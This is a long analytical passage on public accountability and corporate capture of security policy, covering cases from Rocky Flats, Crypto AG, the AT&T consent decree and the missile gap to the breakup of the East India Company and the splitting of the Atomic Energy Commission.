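Rockwell, which operated the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, was prosecuted after FBI agents raided the plant in 1989. It pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury also wanted to indict individuals at Rockwell and the Energy Department, but prosecutors declined. Rockwell had argued that the department knew about and approved its conduct, an example of the problem of many hands. In 1988 Congress had allowed the department to fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules, but it exempted several non-profit operators.

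Workers at nuclear weapons plants waited longer for compensation than the plants' neighbours. In August 1999 the Washington Post reported that workers at a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, had for years unknowingly handled material containing plutonium. The Clinton administration then accepted that weapons work had made people ill, after the government had spent decades helping contractors fight workers' claims. Congress passed a compensation law in October 2000, which included its findings that workers had faced these risks without their knowledge or consent, and that officials had feared bad publicity, liability and demands for hazard pay.

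The law offered $150,000 and medical care, and the scheme paid out $293 million in its first year, according to EHS Today's *$293 Million in Compensation Paid Out to Nuclear Weapon Workers*. It covered cancers caused by radiation, and beryllium disease and silicosis, two lung diseases caused by dust. A second part, added in 2004, widened the benefits for contractors' employees, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DOL Payments to Former Atomic Workers Exceed $4.5 Billion* (2009). By 7 August 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) reports, the scheme had cost $32.98 billion, split almost evenly between compensation and medical bills. It had paid compensation in 119,005 of 258,219 cases, or about 46 per cent. New claims were still arriving, 3,390 of them between April and June 2026. Many claims depend on an estimate of how much radiation a worker received decades ago, which federal scientists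 have to reconstruct where a plant kept poor records.

The scheme compensates people without holding anyone accountable for the harm. The Treasury pays, and workers who qualify generally can't also sue the contractors. The government has explained some of what happened and judged its own conduct, but the companies have paid little, and most of the people responsible had retired or died by 2000.

### Crypto AG

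Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, met the American codebreaker William Friedman in Washington in 1951, and a "gentlemen's understanding" reportedly followed (National Security Archive, 2020). In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. It sold machines with strong encryption to some customers but weakened the encryption for others so that the agencies could read their messages. The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

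The Swiss police twice came close to finding out that German and American intelligence owned Crypto. In 1977 the company's former head of research told them so through army contacts, and said the agencies had it build flaws into its machines. Specialists could not obtain a suspect machine from abroad until 1982, and their tests neither proved nor refuted the claim. By then the police had already decided not to open a criminal investigation. In January 1993 a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, came home after nine months in an Iranian prison on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him, and he talked to the press. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 others connected with the firm, but only two could report any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, and closed the case in 1995 without knowing who the owner was.

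Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that the Americans and Germans owned Crypto AG, according to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Yet it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the firm. It wanted its own access to messages sent on the firm's weakened cipher machines, and later read them using technical information it received with the Americans' consent. The leaders of the service and its successor kept this from every defence minister until 2019. In 2017 the successor's director refused even to accept a written note about it.

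The press had already published much of the story. In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto's machines, which the company denied. In July 1997 the Swiss police gave the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. Public suspicion did not lead to accountability, because the one Swiss body that had the facts kept quiet, and no Swiss body with the power to demand answers had them. GPDel shares some of the blame, because the police kept it informed in 1994 but its files contain no further questions after that June.

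German, American and Swiss journalists exposed the ownership in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, using a leaked internal CIA history that GPDel judged authentic. GPDel opened its inquiry the same week and questioned 32 current and former officials. It concluded that Swiss law had allowed the service to work with a foreign agency through a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. But it also found that it was wrong not to inform ministers, and that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did. An operation can therefore be lawful and still fail Bovens's test completely, as this one did for 27 years.

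The consequences were weak and partly misdirected. GPDel could judge but not punish, and the American and German agencies did not answer to it. The Swiss economics ministry suspended general export licences for the companies that had taken over Crypto's business. Officials also filed a criminal complaint over Crypto's old exports, against the advice of federal prosecutors. GPDel thought the government was trying to pass its political responsibility to the courts.

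### What the secrecy protected

Defenders of such arrangements say secrecy protected real gains in security, and in Crypto's case they are right. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that a CIA account called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century". Intercepted messages helped the United States during the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979, and Switzerland later used decrypted messages when Libya was holding Swiss hostages, according to Swissinfo. GPDel knew of cases in which the decrypted messages had greatly helped Swiss authorities and the army. The same expertise helped Switzerland detect flaws in its own equipment. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that another Swiss manufacturer, which Swiss television later named as Omnisec, had sold insecure devices to the federal government. Publicity would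 have ended the operation at once, because governments would have stopped buying the weak machines.

The benefits of SHAMROCK are much less clear. In its early years the programme gave the Army access to foreign governments' telegrams, some of them in code. But in 1975 an NSA briefer told Snider that it "just wasn't producing very much of value", and the watch lists turned up no foreign plot. Some of the secrecy at the nuclear plants was better justified, because a rival could use emissions data to estimate how much plutonium Hanford was making. That does not justify deleting passages that might encourage lawsuits, or leaving families to drink from contaminated wells.

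Even where secrecy had a good purpose, it only had to keep the facts from an adversary, not from every official and legislator with a duty to ask. That distinction also matters for classified contracts with AI labs and confidential tests of their models. An intelligence service could argue that every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. Swiss ministers also had a reason not to know, because their ignorance could protect Switzerland's legal position. Two Swiss scholars disagree about whether Crypto's work breached the country's neutrality, and one of them, Laurent Goetschel, thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew, Swissinfo reports.

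But ignorance also meant that nobody outside the services could weigh the harms. Bühler and his colleagues faced risks abroad that most of them knew nothing about. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, asks what American officials learned from the intercepts about human rights abuses and whether they had a duty to act. No minister or legislator could ask such questions about Crypto while the services kept its ownership secret.

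GPDel's inquiry suggests that secrets can be shared with a small oversight body without being made public. GPDel took evidence in private and commissioned a former federal judge to examine the intelligence files. His report, about 90 pages long, went only to GPDel and the Swiss government, and GPDel published a separate version without the most sensitive details. GPDel was already overseeing the intelligence services in 1994, when it asked the police who owned Crypto.

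## How companies capture security policy

Capture of security policy occurs when a company, through its own efforts, steadily shifts defence or intelligence decisions towards its interest and away from the public's. The Swiss intelligence service's concealment of who owned Crypto AG does not fit this definition, because the service had its own reasons and no company had to persuade it. Capture is easy to allege because nearly every defence decision makes some company richer. Critics also use the word for almost any rule that a large firm supports, including AI safety laws.

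### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to show:

- what the public interest required, stated so that evidence could prove the statement wrong;
- that policy moved away from that interest and towards the company's;
- that the company intended the change and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

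A company's motive to capture a regulator is a reason to investigate, but neither motive nor benefit proves capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railway regulator, because the regulator would come to see things the railways' way. Historians have often cited his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. They think the American airline regulator comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find it hard to prove the airlines' part. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases.

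The standard helps to distinguish capture from expert advice, ordinary lobbying, and policies that happen to benefit a firm. Expert advice can serve both the adviser and the public, as when DuPont's engineers insisted on the extra fuel channels that later rescued the first Hanford reactor. It becomes a means of capture when a company shapes it to protect itself and officials adopt it unchecked. In ordinary lobbying, opponents can respond, as they did before Congress narrowly approved Lockheed's loan guarantee in 1971. A policy can also benefit firms that did not bring it about. The Korean War, for example, enriched American aircraft makers, but they had not started it.

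Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still gains from the policy, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off without the policy or with a completely new one. They call capture corrosive if it loosens rules or their enforcement.

The first requirement is unusually hard to meet in security policy, because the public interest often depends on what a rival state is secretly building. A forecast that proves wrong may still have been reasonable when officials relied on it.

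### AT&T and its manufacturer, 1949–1956

After the Second World War AT&T supplied most American telephone service and bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer it owned. The two companies each owned half of Bell Laboratories, a research company. On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued both for monopolising telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate them, make Western Electric give up its half of Bell Laboratories, and make AT&T license its patents. The fullest account of what followed is a 1959 report by the antitrust subcommittee of the House of Representatives. Harold Greene, the federal judge in the case that led to AT&T's break-up in 1984, drew on it heavily in his opinion (Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*).

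On 28 February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories, M. J. Kelly, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended. The same day, AT&T's lawyer told the attorney general that preparing for trial was taking key people away from defence work. Lovett wrote to the Justice Department on 20 March to request a postponement, which the attorney general refused. According to the subcommittee, nobody in the Defense Department had investigated whether a trial would slow defence production, or whether the people doing that work would be needed in court.

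The company tried again when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. On 27 June its general counsel, T. B. Price, talked to the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell wanted a way "to get rid of the case" and thought AT&T could easily find practices to give up without really hurting its business. Price wrote this account for the company eight months later, so the wording may flatter his efforts. The subcommittee believed Price and accused Brownell of partiality.

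That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T for a memorandum explaining why the outcome of the case mattered to the department. AT&T's draft read as if the department had written it. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent the attorney general a letter that matched the draft except for two minor changes. Wilson wrote that splitting off Western Electric would break up an organisation on which critical defence projects relied, and would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

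Negotiations lasted until December 1955. The Justice Department asked the FCC, which regulated telephones, whether it thought separating Western Electric from AT&T was necessary, and told AT&T about the request. AT&T then lobbied each commissioner individually, and the commission replied that separation was not essential. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric), a staff lawyer had drafted a paragraph admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, but the commissioners left it out.

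On 24 January 1956 a judge in New Jersey approved a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The transcript of the hearing is six pages long. The judge asked only one substantive question, which was whether firms that licensed Bell patents would also receive a general explanation of the know-how. The government's lawyer said yes. AT&T interpreted its obligation differently, but its lawyer did not correct the answer.

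The decree did require AT&T to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty, and to stay out of every business except regulated communications. This kept the company out of the computer industry, though its managers did not then regard that as a great loss, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American courts. Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell companies and the government.

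### Did the Pentagon need AT&T whole?

AT&T's defenders can reply that the Defense Department was right. Western Electric built anti-aircraft missiles and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air defence network. In May 1949, four months after his Justice Department sued AT&T, President Truman asked the company to take over Sandia, the laboratory that engineered nuclear weapons. AT&T's president pointed out that the lawsuit would destroy the combination of research and manufacturing that the government wanted to use. AT&T ran Sandia until 1993 without profit, much as DuPont had run Hanford.

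The government needed Western Electric's defence work, but this does not show that it needed AT&T to own the company. Western Electric could have kept its defence contracts under new owners, and a court could have delayed the sale until the urgent projects were complete. Lovett had asked only for a postponement, but Wilson asked the Justice Department to stop seeking separation altogether, in the same month that the Korean armistice removed the wartime reason for delay.

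Separation might not have helped telephone customers either. California's regulator had found Western Electric's prices 45 per cent below the average of independent manufacturers. The comparison is not decisive, because the largest buyer in the independents' market bought from its own subsidiary. Still, the government's belief that its 1949 demands would serve the public was untested, and the settlement ensured that no court would test it.

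By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent and action is about as strong as such evidence gets. AT&T wrote a cabinet secretary's argument for him, and the papers survive. It is less certain that AT&T's campaign caused the settlement. Before Wilson's letter existed, Brownell had already told Price that he wanted to end the case. The new head of the antitrust division had inherited 144 cases and wanted to settle as many as he could, and he settled a suit against IBM the day after AT&T's. AT&T therefore captured the Defense Department's advice and probably influenced the final terms. The settlement still gave the public access to the patents and limited the monopoly's spread, so it fits weak capture better than strong capture.

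A Democratic subcommittee wrote the 1959 report about a Republican administration, and the Justice Department refused to show the subcommittee its files. The subcommittee worked instead from the papers of AT&T, the Defense Department and the FCC, so the central facts do not depend on its opinions. The Defense Department also gave AT&T everything it had given the subcommittee, including letters between cabinet members, a day after the company asked.

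### Battleships in 1909

H. H. Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, a British firm owned by three shipbuilders. The firm wanted more naval orders for heavy guns and mountings. From 1906 he warned officials that Krupp, the German arms maker, was greatly expanding its capacity to make them, which would let Germany build battleships faster than it admitted. On 3 March 1909 he repeated the warning to members of the Cabinet.

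On 16 March ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, by spring 1912. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, spoke of 21 or even 25. The Liberal government had been split between ordering four new ships and six. It ordered four, obtained authority to order four more, and announced in July that it would build all eight.

Germany had nine dreadnoughts at the end of March 1912, and Britain had 15. The German ambassador had told the British in 1909 that his country would not have 13 until the end of 1912, and by then it had exactly 13. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme, later wrote that there had been no secret German ships.

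Mulliner plainly wanted orders and worked for them, but the evidence that he moved the government is much weaker. He had been sending warnings for nearly three years with little effect, and ministers took the danger seriously only when the Admiralty's own information pointed the same way. Germany had in fact promised shipyards contracts for two ships in autumn 1908, before its parliament voted the money. The admirals wanted more ships whatever Mulliner said. Much of what the public learned about his role came from his own letters to The Times, written after the firm replaced him, and he had reason to exaggerate that role. The firm replaced him with Rear-Admiral Reginald Bacon, who had recently been director of naval ordnance, and it went on to make gun mountings for British battleships.

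It is also unclear whether the extra ships harmed the public. They cost a great deal and probably intensified the naval race, but Britain's lead was uncomfortably narrow when war came in 1914. Churchill thought he had been right about the numbers in 1909 and wrong about "the deep tides of destiny". The scare therefore meets only one part of the standard, the company's intent and action. The forecast was badly wrong, but would probably have been wrong without Mulliner.

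### The Nye Committee

Between the wars many people believed that arms makers had caused the First World War, and they often cited Mulliner as an example. In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family.

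Using company files it had the power to demand, the committee showed that the American submarine builder Electric Boat and its British counterpart, Vickers, had divided the world market between them. It also found that arms salesmen had bribed officials in Latin America and China, and that American shipbuilders had colluded on bids for naval contracts. The US Army and Navy had helped companies sell weapons abroad, partly because foreign orders kept open factories that the services would need in a war. This suggests that industry was not simply leading the state.

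The Nye Committee failed to prove that companies had brought about the First World War or American entry into it. Its best evidence was that American lenders provided about $2.3 billion to the Allies and only about $27 million to Germany between 1915 and early 1917, which gave bankers a strong interest in an Allied victory. But the committee could not connect that interest to President Wilson's decision to go to war, which followed Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare. In its 1936 report, the committee conceded that the evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers".

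Lobbying probably also made little difference at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. Three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement there to limit warships. The conference failed, and the public learned of the arrangement in 1929, when Shearer sued the firms for more money. But Britain and the United States already disagreed about cruisers, and would probably have continued to do so without him.

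Four of the committee's seven members recommended that the government own enough factories to make its warships, guns and ammunition, and the other three preferred strict regulation. Congress did not nationalise the industry, but in 1935 it made arms exporters register and obtain licences. The inquiry ended early in 1936, after Nye accused the late President Wilson of misleading the Senate about the Allies' secret treaties, and angry Democrats refused it more money.

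### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The CIA and the armed services issued joint forecasts, from which the services often dissented.

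| Estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast, August 1958 | 1961–62 | 500, if Moscow chose to build them |
| Joint forecast, February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| Air Force dissent, June 1961 | mid-1961 | about 120 |
| Army and Navy dissent, June 1961 | mid-1961 | only a few |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
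| Historians' later count | 1961 | about 4–6 |

The estimates fell because American satellites, which first returned photographs in August 1960, repeatedly failed to find the missiles. The United States had dozens of ICBMs by late 1961, so the missile gap was in its favour.

Industry contributed to the missile gap scare. Thomas Lanphier, a vice-president of Convair, which built the Atlas missile, gave alarming figures to Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of Eisenhower's defence budgets who wanted to be president. Lanphier had been Symington's assistant when Symington ran the Air Force. In August 1958 Symington argued to the CIA's director and to Eisenhower that official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low.

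Rivalry between the services explains the disagreements better. The Air Force, which operated the ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and most accurate ones. The officers may not have been lying, because the evidence was thin enough for each service to believe what suited it. Democrats also used the missile gap in the 1960 election, and Eisenhower could not fully rebut them without revealing the secret spy flights that made him doubt it.

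Spending did not fall back when the missile gap disappeared. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force had wanted but more than some White House advisers thought necessary. Boeing was the main contractor for Minuteman. Convair's Atlas, which Lanphier had campaigned for, had been retired as a weapon by 1965.

Policy therefore changed because of a false forecast, and a company did push for the change. But the Air Force would have wanted the missiles anyway, and a military service that influences policy to benefit its own budget is not a company capturing the state. In January 1961 Eisenhower warned of unwarranted influence by a "military-industrial complex", "whether sought or unsought". Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers only influence that a company seeks. If contractors, officers and members of Congress all favour more missiles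 out of self-interest, the public may lose as much as it would from capture, even though there is no plan to uncover.

### Officials who move to contractors

Lanphier and Bacon had both worked for the government before they worked for its suppliers. Such moves are common. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 recent senior or acquisition officials from the Defense Department in 2019, or 1.7 per cent of the 100,660 such officials who had left since 2014. An earlier GAO count found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. The GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen or helped to award.

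The clearest proven case is Darleen Druyun's. As a senior Air Force procurement official, she negotiated for a job at Boeing while handling a $23.5 billion plan to lease its tanker aircraft, and she later admitted favouring the company. She went to prison for nine months, Boeing's former finance chief was also jailed, and the government cancelled the lease. There was evidence of intent and action on both sides, and the corruption came to light because a Senate committee and prosecutors examined the deal.

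To see whether such bargains are typical, Emery and Faccio (2024), in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one former official from the 187 agencies in the study, and about 18 per cent had one who joined within two years of leaving an agency. The study compares each firm's contracts with an agency before and after such a hire, allowing for changes that affected the whole firm, or the agency's dealings with the whole industry, in the same year. Contracts should rise before the hire if firms were paying officials for past favours, and afterwards if firms were using what the recruit knew.

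Emery and Faccio found that a firm was 75 per cent more likely to win a contract from an agency in the year before it hired one of the agency's officials, and 82 per cent more likely in the year after, than it had been three or more years before the hire. When they compared these firms with similar ones that had made no such hire, only the later increase remained statistically significant. Firms that hired presidential appointees, who had the most power to grant favours, did not win more contracts before the appointees left government. Contracts also did not increase after firms hired people who had left government long before, typically 14 years earlier. Emery and Faccio conclude that firms hire officials mostly for their current knowledge, in which they include personal connections. But firms may also hire an agency's officials because they already expect more business from it.

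Contracts signed while a firm had a recent official in a top post were more than twice as likely to end in a higher price, at 2.10 per cent against 0.86 per cent for other firms. The average increase was also larger, at 238 per cent of the original value against 188 per cent. Multiplying the likelihood by the average increase gives an expected overrun of 5.00 per cent for firms with a recent official and 1.62 per cent for the others. Applied to $813 billion of contracts, the difference of 3.38 per cent comes to $27.5 billion in extra public spending over 19 years. The effect was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which usually cover simpler work, so complexity does not explain it. *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) suggests that a former official can help a firm bid low and renegotiate later.

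The total is a rough estimate because it applies the average percentage growth across contracts of all sizes to a sum made up mostly of large contracts. If large contracts grow by smaller percentages, the true cost is lower. The study also measures only what the government paid, not whether former officials changed what it thought it needed.

Small firms may benefit in ways that also help the government. In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) followed more than 400 former officials who joined venture capital firms. Good officials may choose investors that are already doing well. To find hires unrelated to the investors' success, the study uses the 2019 federal shutdown, which pushed officials from some agencies into the job market more than others. Start-ups that had a former official as lead investor or director won nearly $1 million more in federal awards over five years, compared with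 an average of $0.26 million. Most of the gain came from companies the investors backed after the official arrived, which suggests the officials were good at choosing companies that agencies would fund.

Access also mattered. American law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former office for a year after they leave. Eliet-Doillet found that start-ups won awards from other parts of the government during that year, but almost none from the official's old office until the ban expired. Britain's rules can allow quicker contact. A special adviser left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023, joined the German defence company Helsing that November, and attended a meeting at the ministry with the company the following February. Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) found no evidence that the adviser had broken any rule.

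## How governments undid such ties in peacetime

Undoing a tie between a firm and a state means ending it, or loosening it until each side can again act against the other. The Allies broke up IG Farben after defeating Nazi Germany, the state it had served, but a government acting in peacetime has to work through its own laws and courts, and its armed forces may still need the company while it does so.

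Governments have used four main tools. A legislature can withdraw a company's privileges one by one, as Parliament did with the East India Company. It can split a public body whose duties conflict, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Commission. Prosecutors can ask a court to break up a firm. These cases often end in a consent decree, a settlement that the court enters as a binding order. This is how AT&T lost its local telephone companies. A government can also sell its stake, as Britain did with BP between 1977 and 1987. A sale is quick, but it gives up only the powers that came with the shares, and in BP's case officials had hardly used them.

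### Taking the East India Company apart

When Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773, it also passed the Regulating Act, which put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors with some authority over the company's other Indian governments. The act let the Crown appoint judges to a new court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, war and government. The company kept its trade, army and territory, and ministers could not change its orders.

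By 1783 wars against the Marathas and Mysore had put the company back in financial trouble, and parliamentary committees had collected evidence of misrule. Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed a bill to give the company's powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents said he wanted the Indian jobs for his friends. George III let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the ministry.

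William Pitt the Younger took less from the company in the India Act of 1784. A Board of Control of ministers and other privy councillors could read all its papers on government and rewrite its orders to India. The directors kept the trade and the right to appoint most officials, which was worth a great deal to their families and friends. This division of power lasted, with changes, until 1858, as Ilbert's history of the statutes shows.

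Parliament had renewed the company's charter for twenty years in 1793, so it had to decide in 1813 whether to renew it again. Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British exports, and merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other cities petitioned for a share of the Indian trade. The act of 1813 opened that trade to them but let the company keep its monopoly on tea and on trade with China. It also declared the Crown sovereign over the company's territories, an issue ministers had avoided in 1767.

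No comparable emergency prompted the act of 1833. The charter was expiring again, free traders were strong in the newly reformed House of Commons, and the company's own trade with India was no longer worth much. Parliament ended the China monopoly and told the company to close its commercial business, leaving it only to govern India on the Crown's behalf. The terms were good for shareholders, who received a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, paid from Indian revenues. Parliament could buy them out after forty years at twice the stock's face value. In 1853 another act replaced the directors' right to appoint civil servants with an examination.

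In 1857 soldiers of the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. An act of August 1858 transferred the company's territory, army and powers to the Crown, under a secretary of state in London. Much less changed in India, where Lord Canning, the governor-general, stayed on with the added title of viceroy and the company's civil servants kept their posts. Thousands of its European soldiers, however, took their discharge when the Crown would not pay them a new enlistment bounty. The company survived as an office that paid dividends until Parliament bought out the shareholders, and it dissolved on 1 June 1874. By then Indian taxpayers had paid its shareholders about £25 million in dividends, although it no longer traded.

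This slow method made the takeover much easier for the government. In 1772 ministers had nobody ready to collect Bengal's taxes, but by 1858 they had supervised the tax collectors for 74 years and could simply take them over.

It did much less for Indians. The act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". But the ministers who now controlled the company also wanted an empire, and its territory grew enormously under governors-general they had approved. The directors sometimes opposed these governors' wars as too expensive.

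### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The conflict of interest in American nuclear power was inside a government agency. A 1946 law had made atomic energy a state monopoly. In 1954 Congress let private utilities own reactors under licence and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the technology and protecting the public from it. Gross (1976) explains in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that the AEC's licensing staff worked separately from its developers, but the same five commissioners directed both. By the time a public hearing on a reactor began, the staff had usually settled their concerns with the utility. The AEC rarely refused a permit, and opponents came to see the hearings as a "stacked deck".

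The conflict did the most damage over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs a backup system to flood the core before it melts. Engineers had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity if the backup failed. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that containment might fail too, which made the backup cooling essential. The AEC nevertheless moved money from safety tests on existing designs to the fast breeder, a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used and that the commission's chairman called a national priority.

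In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the break that had drained the model. The model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model differed from a real reactor in many other ways, so the test did not prove that existing plants were unsafe. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation. The AEC published interim safety rules in June 1971, partly to keep licensing moving.

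The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded in 1969, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts. The AEC then held a general hearing on emergency cooling, hoping to avoid the same argument over every plant. The hearing began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes, but the public had watched the AEC's experts disagree with one another. In those years the AEC also lost a lawsuit over its environmental reviews and had to drop a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine whose geology it had not properly studied.

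Critics said the industry had captured the AEC. The charge is weak by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress had given the AEC its duty to promote nuclear power, and the commission itself wanted the breeder reactor that drained the safety budget. The AEC's regulatory staff also imposed many requirements that the industry opposed. The AEC's bias came mostly from its having to both promote and regulate nuclear power, so separating the two duties was a sensible remedy.

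People had suggested separate agencies soon after 1954, so worries about safety alone did not produce the split. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) traces how the idea became law. President Nixon's 1971 plan to reorganise energy policy would have left the AEC largely intact, and he did not propose a separate nuclear regulator until June 1973. That November, after Arab producers had cut oil supplies, he asked Congress to deal with energy research and nuclear licensing before the rest of his plan. Nixon wanted faster licensing, while the committee also cited growing criticism of the AEC's conflicting duties. Both the industry and antinuclear activists welcomed the new regulator, for different reasons, according to the NRC (2014).

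President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and two agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (2025) by Wellock and Boyle, the agencies' official historians. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories, the weapons work and research into new reactors, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. Both the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

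Congress gave the NRC its own research office and five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Its rulings on safety were final, whereas the AEC's commissioners could overrule their safety staff for the sake of development. But the Energy Department and its contractors do not need an NRC licence for their own reactors, as Ponangi and Lutz (2025) explain, so the old conflict between development and safety continued at the weapons plants. A separate regulator could not rule out accidents either. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted, and the NRC lost much of its credibility because of the confused official response.

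### Whether the separation has weakened since 2025

The two agencies are still separate, but the president now has much more control over the regulator. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. In May, *Executive Order 14300* (2025) required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, cut staff, and decide within 18 months whether a new reactor may be built and operated. In *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House complained that only two reactors begun since 1978 had entered commercial service, blamed an overly cautious culture, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

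That June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. No president had dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. An official from Trump's cost-cutting team who was posted to the NRC reportedly said he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" designs the Energy Department had already approved.

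The law had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the 91-year-old precedent that protected members of independent agencies in this way (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). Critics said presidents could use the ruling against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

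The promoting departments may also gain influence over the NRC's reviews. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let it use design information from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department (formerly Defense) had already demonstrated. Reusing good test data makes sense, and the NRC would still decide. But if it came to accept those departments' conclusions as well as their data, the promoters would again be judging their own projects. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects to another part of the 2025 orders, which requires the NRC to consult the same two departments about radiation limits. It argues that both have reason to speed up the power supply for AI.

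Much of the 1974 arrangement is still in place. Commercial reactors still need an NRC licence, and the order did not change the underlying law (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent, because presidents chose its members and approved its budget, and some used appointments to make the rules stricter or looser. Its commissioners have also been very slow, taking 270 days on average since 2019 to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. Stein puts more weight on checks inside the agency, where career staff evaluate each application and a committee of outside experts reviews it in public. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find that the recent reforms have improved efficiency, but warn that further changes could damage the NRC's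 independence and public confidence.

The Supreme Court's ruling, which came after Stein wrote, makes the political influence he describes much stronger. Under the AEC, five commissioners could put development ahead of safety. A president who wants reactors quickly can now try to do the same by dismissing commissioners who object. He would have to do it openly, though, and the published reviews by the staff and the expert committee would show what they had advised. The separation is therefore weaker than it was in 2024 but stronger than it was under the AEC.

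### Breaking up AT&T

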